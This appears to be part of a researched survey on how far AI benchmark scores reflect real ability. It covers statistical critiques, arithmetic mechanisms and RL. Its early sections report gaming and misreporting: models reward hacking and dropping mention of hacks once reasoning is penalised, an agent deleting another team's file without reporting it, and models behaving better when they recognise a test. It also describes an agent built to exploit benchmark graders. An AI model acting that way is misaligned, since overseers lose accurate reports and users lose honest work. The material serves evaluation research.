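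If the number of reward hacks also rose by 26 per cent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, and hacks it mentioned openly would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted words in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement even though the total number of hacks had risen.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. Mentions of reward hacking stayed roughly constant in that run. This is evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although two small runs can't establish how large the effect would be elsewhere.

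METR recommends that when the monitor catches an exploit, the developer repair the scoring code instead of punishing the model. In the example at the start of this section, the exploit would then earn nothing and honest work would still earn 0.2, so training would favour honest work. But on a task that the model never solves honestly, both would earn nothing, so the repair would stop rewarding the exploit without training the model to give it up.

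### Auditing benchmarks before release

Benchmark designers can look for flaws before any model takes the test. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to search a benchmark for weaknesses and prove them by getting a high score without doing the tasks. The agent had to use the benchmark's normal entry point and only the information and actions available to a model under test.

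BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten widely used benchmarks and obtained near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any of the tasks. The nine included SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had already stopped using for other reasons. In common flaws, the agent and the grader shared an environment, or the grader trusted output that the agent could alter. Other benchmarks left the answers where the agent could read them or accepted any reply that contained certain words. These results show that a model could exploit such flaws but don't measure how often models do, and some of the flaws may never affect an ordinary run.

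After one round of repairs, BenchJack's original exploits mostly stopped working, but it found new ones when it searched again. The share of vulnerable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, all of which already kept the agent well separated from the grader. After three rounds, fewer than 10 per cent of their tasks were vulnerable, and two of the four, WebArena and OSWorld, had no vulnerable tasks left. Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmarks that run the agent and grader in the same process need a different design, because further patches won't help.

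Reaching zero means only that BenchJack found nothing more. The repair program and the auditor both ran on the same coding agent, Claude Code, so they may have missed the same flaws. A stronger model may also find a flaw that both missed, so Shao and colleagues recommend a new audit whenever the tasks, agents or grading software change.

### Reviewing transcripts and reporting both scores

Reviewing transcripts can catch exploits that an audit missed, but reviewers miss cases too. METR checked one set of runs by an earlier Claude model in two ways, by inspecting unusually high scores and by having a language model read the transcripts. Together, the two methods found five cases of cheating. Both found two of them, only the language model found another two, and only the score inspection found the fifth.

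Cheating is particularly hard to detect in long transcripts. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their language-model judge overlooked signs of it in transcripts of more than 100 messages. They added a program that searched for suspicious commands, had the judge reconsider cases where the two disagreed, and sent unresolved cases to a person. This is practical for 1,518 transcripts, but much less so for the number of transcripts a developer produces during training.

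Outsiders learn little from a review if the developer publishes only the pass rate. Kouremetis and colleagues read reports from the seven companies whose models they tested, and found that four had evaluated hacking skills but none reported checking those results for cheating. Anthropic had reported a pass rate of nearly 100 per cent on Cybench for Claude Opus 4.6 and called the benchmark saturated. When the researchers ran the same model on 23 Cybench tasks with no rule against cheating, it passed 20 and solved 15 honestly. Anthropic did exclude cheating from a later model's programming scores.

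Kouremetis and colleagues want every such evaluation to report the solve rate. That would correct an inflated score, but the results for Opus 4.8 show that the solve rate should be measured in runs where the prompt forbids cheating. Otherwise, a model that takes a shortcut whenever one is available will look less capable than it is. This matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, where underestimating a model is more harmful than overestimating it.

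### What a low cheating rate can show

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

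OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8 per cent of runs, and GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1 per cent. Google's models varied widely, with 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal reports 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is far too large to be chance, so the models did behave differently in these scenarios. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers probably didn't train on them. The difference between 0.8 and 1.1 per cent means much less, because adding or removing a single scenario could change the order at the top. A model would average 0.8 per cent if it cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24.

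A model with a low average cheating rate may also cheat often under other conditions. Rogero cites a benchmark on which models that did not cheat on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. That fits the simple account of training, in which an exploit has the greatest advantage where honest work rarely succeeds. Anyone planning to use an agent on difficult research tasks therefore needs a cheating rate measured on tasks of similar difficulty.

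Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's and users' preferences as a test, and submitted the code that users preferred. They selected this example, so it shows that such behaviour occurs but not how often. A model may also not mention its suspicion. The same paper cites work by Anthropic that found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

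Researchers can measure whether signs of being tested change how often a model cheats by giving it the same tasks with and without those signs. If it cheats less when the signs are present, a recognisable test will underestimate how often it cheats in ordinary use.

METR was partly reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's frequent cheating was easy to see and that OpenAI had detected and reported related incidents, which suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious problems too. METR added that it could become more worried if later models showed far less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Five months later, GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 1.1 per cent on a different test from Gray Swan. Either better training or better concealment could explain such a low rate. According to METR, an ordinary pre-release test cannot determine which, because that requires deep access to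 the developer's internal systems.

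## Up to December 2026: evidence that separates ability from surface strategies

Even without leaked questions, flattery or cheating, a score may not show how the model reached its answers. New questions of a familiar kind, such as those in GSM1k, can rule out memorised answers but not methods that work only under familiar conditions. From 2023 onwards, researchers therefore argued over whether higher scores reflected greater ability.

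The sceptics' strongest argument is that models can do well by matching questions to the many worked problems in their training text, and that their scores fall when someone changes the questions so that this no longer works. The strongest counterargument is that many of these falls were small or had ordinary causes, and that by late 2026 AI had solved problems whose answers nobody knew.

### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

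In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) created "counterfactual" versions of eleven tasks by changing a rule in each while keeping the general procedure the same. In one, models had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, which carries at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 62, one adds 7 and 2 to make nine, writes 0 and carries 1. Then 2, 6 and the carried 1 also make nine, so the answer is 100, compared with 89 in base 10.

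Working step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2 per cent of the sums right in base 10 and 38.6 per cent in base 9. It had mostly understood how base 9 works, because it could give the number that follows a given one correctly 90 per cent of the time. In another task, the researchers swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops in chess and asked whether an opening was legal. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.8 to 53.6 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

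GPT-4 also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10. This suggests that part of its skill depended on conditions common in its training text.

These drops point to a surface strategy only if the changed tasks are no harder. Wu and colleagues concede they can't guarantee this, since sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average. People would probably also be slower in base 9. The researchers expect people would succeed with enough time, but they didn't test this.

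When Wu and colleagues put 16 worked examples in the prompt in a follow-up, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 38.6 to 88.4 per cent in base 9 and from 60.2 to 99.9 per cent in base 8. There are thousands of possible sums, so GPT-4 must already have had most of the ability it needed. Models that did better on the ordinary tasks also tended to do better on the changed ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist, and that ordinary tests still carry information about both.

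### Old problems with new numbers

The best-known sceptical study is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024). They turned 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They reported that all 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, and suggested that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

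The results table is less uniform than that, with 22 scores falling and three rising. Phi-2 fell from 53.0 to 41.4 per cent and Gemma2-9b-it from 87.0 to 79.1, but GPT-4o fell only from 95.0 to 94.9. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers.

Each model's original score came from only 100 questions. For a model with a true accuracy of 85 per cent, the standard error of such a score is

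√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) = 0.036

or 3.6 points, so chance could easily produce a fall of 5 points. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* tested each model separately and found that only three did significantly worse on the new questions, while one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better. Even some of these results are doubtful. Mirzadeh and colleagues' table gives Llama3-8b, and Gemma-7b among the three that did worse, exactly the same averages and standard deviations on the new questions as their instruction-tuned versions, which may be a copying error. For seven models chosen to be roughly independent of one another, the post found weak evidence of a general decline (p = 0.047).

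The new numbers also tended to be larger. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, the original problem has 62 toys, while the new versions have between 100 and 500. The post estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic in that problem right 86.6 per cent of the time with numbers close to the original and 82.1 per cent with the new ones. That 4.5-point drop is similar to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the estimated drop from the same change is only 0.8 points.

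Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and allowed for some templates being harder than others. Eight models showed a significant change, before correction for running 20 tests. When they also accounted for the size of the numbers, the change remained significant in only four models.

The causes seemed to differ between models. Phi-2's score no longer fell when it wrote Python code and left the arithmetic to the computer, which suggests that weak arithmetic had caused the fall. The scores of Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral fell only with the original prompt format, and Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except learned patterns. All 20 models were old and had fewer than 30 billion parameters, so these results establish little about later models.

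Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that averages don't show whether a model solves the same problems in every version of the test. Two models could both average 80 out of 100, one by always solving the same 80 problems and the other by having an 80 per cent chance on each. Only the first behaves like a pupil who has mastered some kinds of problem and not others. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that Gemma2-9b often failed a problem it had solved before, even when only the names had changed. This is better evidence for their view than the fall in the average, but we would also expect it from a model that has the skill but uses it unreliably.

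### Clauses that should not matter

Mirzadeh and colleagues got their most striking result by adding a clause that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. With such clauses, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9 to 63.1 per cent and o1-preview's from 92.7 to 77.4 per cent. These falls are too large to be due to chance, and the statistical critics accept that every model did worse.

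*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) cast doubt on the questions with a rerun. Apple had not released the originals, so the study used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new clauses in the same style and GPT-5.5 to judge whether each was irrelevant. Only 117 passed. One rejected clause gave the same item's sale price the month before, 12 euros, which left two prices in the problem. With the full set, the models' scores fell about as much as in the original study. With the 117 approved clauses, they fell by at most 2 points, which could be chance.

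The rerun included the version of GPT-4o that was current at the time of the original study. Its smaller fall must therefore come from the questions rather than from progress since 2024. That supports the view that models often used the extra detail because details in a question are usually meant to matter.

But GPT-5.5 is a language model, so its filter may have removed the clauses that confuse language models along with those that are ambiguous. This is less of a concern because the falls were still indistinguishable from zero when a second model kept 36 per cent of the clauses instead of 12. A panel of people would be a better check. Ambiguity also doesn't account for every original error. In one problem, o1-preview reduced a shopper's bill by 10 per cent because prices had been lower the year before, although the question gave current prices and asked what the shopper should pay now.

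### Newer models on changed tasks

Rewording now makes little difference to the strongest models on easy tests. *TEMPER* (2026) rewrote problems in emotional language. Thirteen of 14 open models did significantly worse on GSM8K, while GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and o3 lost a statistically insignificant 1 to 3 per cent. These three models had scored above 94 per cent on the original problems, however, and McCoy and colleagues found that o1's weaknesses on rare tasks reappeared only when the items became harder.

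Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, made two versions of a football database, one accurate and one with altered facts, such as a player's citizenship or a country's capital. They asked models 214 matched questions of varying difficulty about each version and told them to use only the tables supplied. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on both versions when it only had to look up one row. It did 10 points worse on the altered version when it had to combine tables, and 19 points worse when it also had to order, count or compare records.

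The matched questions had the same wording and required the same steps, so extra difficulty is an unlikely explanation. Wang and Liu also read the models' explanations and found many that relied on real-world facts instead of the table. The 19 points come from 14 of 74 questions, and the prompt did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost only about 5 points on the hardest questions.

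Changed tasks can also be hard for reasons unrelated to surface strategies. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports that six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were far from perfect at working out the long-term consequences of an altered premise. A low score on such questions is evidence of a surface strategy only if the model does much better on equally demanding questions about the real world.

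### How models add

Behaviour leaves some doubt about which procedure a model uses, so other researchers examined the computation itself. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four open models answer simple sums without writing out the steps. The researchers gave a model a prompt such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's output with the output it had produced for a different sum. If this shifted the model away from the correct answer, 158, the component mattered.

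In Llama3-8B, a small circuit of components preserved 96 per cent of the model's performance on a measure based on its score for the right answer. In the layers that produced the answer, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough.

Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One became active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. The researchers matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to rules of this kind. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can identify it. For example, only 158 fits three rules that favour results from 150 to 180, results ending in 8, and results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

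Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a general algorithm nor memorised answers. They examined only sums that the models got right, and the numbers they used with Llama3-8B went no higher than 1,000.

Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar combination in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces how the model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the total, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the 1, as in school arithmetic, so a model's explanation is poor evidence of its method. The researchers also found the same last-digit mechanism at work in prompts that didn't look like sums, such as predicting the year of a journal volume.

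### Can a set of heuristics be an ability?

The rules described in these findings must cover many sums at once, because about 500,000 pairs of whole numbers have a total of 1,000 or less, far too many for 3,200 neurons to store one sum each. This is how a model can answer sums it has never seen. The rules can also give exact answers. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include only one with a given last digit, so a sufficiently close estimate and the correct last digit determine the answer. The findings therefore do not prove that models only imitate arithmetic.

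A rule for results between 150 and 180 is useless for five-digit sums. A model with only rules like this can add small numbers, but it lacks a general skill like column addition, which works for numbers of any length.

A model can overcome this limit by writing out its working. People who add long numbers on paper also rely on memorised facts, the 100 sums of two single digits, and apply them one column at a time. A model that reliably adds small numbers can do the same if it writes out each column and carries correctly. A model found to use heuristics may therefore still have the wider ability, provided it can combine them correctly on problems longer or less familiar than those it trained on.

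### What reinforcement learning adds

RL raised scores on mathematics and programming tests sharply, but it could have done so by teaching new methods or by making existing ones more reliable. To distinguish these, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after RL using a measure called pass@k. This is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

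pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice, researchers generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k attempts contains at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 10 attempts of which 2 are correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78 per cent.

A hypothetical test with one easy and one hard problem shows how the ranking of two models can reverse. The figures for each problem are success rates per attempt.

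| Model | Easy problem | Hard problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

RL has made this model much better on a single attempt. But it has also removed the rare approach that solved the hard problem, so the original model solves more problems when it has many attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this reversal in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models were ahead when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k was large. The researchers concluded that the RL methods they tested mostly made models more likely to use reasoning they already had. By contrast, training on a stronger model's worked solutions could add new reasoning.

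One reply is that more attempts also give a model more chances to guess the answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would be right at least once in 256 attempts about 23 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues had read some of the solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning behind most of the base model's successes there. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By that measure, the RL-trained model they tested stayed ahead of its base model on AIME even with many attempts.

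Another reply is that the training was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. It then solved some problems that the base model had failed on every attempt. The original finding therefore describes particular training runs and does not establish a limit on RL.

Greater reliability is also a real gain, because most users ask once and can't tell which of 256 answers is right. But it doesn't guarantee that the skill transfers. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that an RL-trained model with 7 billion parameters scored 74.8 per cent on ordinary questions and 41.2 per cent on questions whose premises contradicted familiar facts.

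### Problems nobody had solved

A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximations is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

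This is much stronger evidence of ability than a high exam score. The proof was not in the training data, and a new construction is hard to explain as a familiar argument with the details changed. The AI presumably drew on known techniques, as mathematicians do. OpenAI also released a formal version for the proof checker Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so fluent writing could not have hidden a gap.

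The proof doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. Publishing only the best of many attempts can inflate a test score, but it can't make an invalid proof valid. The number of failures therefore doesn't weaken the evidence that AI can do original mathematics, though it matters for judging how reliably AI can do so. A proof checker also makes a high pass@k useful in practice. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, 256 attempts will almost certainly include a success, and the checker will identify it.

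### Paid work

Most paid work has no such checker, so the Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and counts how often the result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on about 21 per cent each.

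A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is hard to attribute to a better grasp of the test format, because the agent has to deliver work that a client could use. But developers now publish their scores on the index, so they have a reason to optimise for it, and human judges can reward presentation over substance. Even if the scores are accurate, the best model fell short of the professional standard on more than half of the projects.

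### Checkable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones. One reason to expect this gap is that an automatic check makes it easy to reward good answers during RL and, after training, to pick out the one good attempt among hundreds. There is no such check for a task such as advising a company on its strategy, where experts may disagree for years about the quality of an answer.

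The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks can grow even while models improve at both. If success on checkable tasks rises from 50 to 95 per cent while success on open-ended tasks rises from 10 to 30, the gap grows from 40 points to 65 even though the second rate has tripled. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) supports this. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested, and they were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. The evidence for the second finding is necessarily less precise, because tasks that are hard to score are harder to measure as well as harder to train on.

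The most sweeping sceptical argument of 2026 treats this gap as permanent. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing situations unlike those of the past, so no training data can represent them adequately. A simple formula shows what is right about their claim that a benchmark score covers only one fixed pool of questions. Suppose a model succeeds on a share a of the tasks that resemble its test, and such tasks make up a share w of its future work. Its overall success rate is

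wa + (1 − w)b

where b is its unknown success rate on everything else. With a = 0.95 and w = 0.7, the overall rate could be anywhere from 66.5 to 96.5 per cent, and the benchmark alone can't narrow the range.

But this argument is about what a benchmark can guarantee, and it doesn't show that b is low. Landgrebe and Smith accept that flawed tests are not evidence that an ability is absent, and base their claim about general intelligence on a separate theory of complex systems. They also make the testable prediction that tests with constantly renewed, unpublished material will show that machines can't cope with sequences of text absent from their training data.

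In that general form, the prediction conflicts with the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which required a long and original argument. A narrower version, limited to open-ended situations where nothing can check the result, could still be true. The rise in the Remote Labor Index counts against it, but the index consists of freelance projects with client briefs, which are only part of what people mean by open-ended work.
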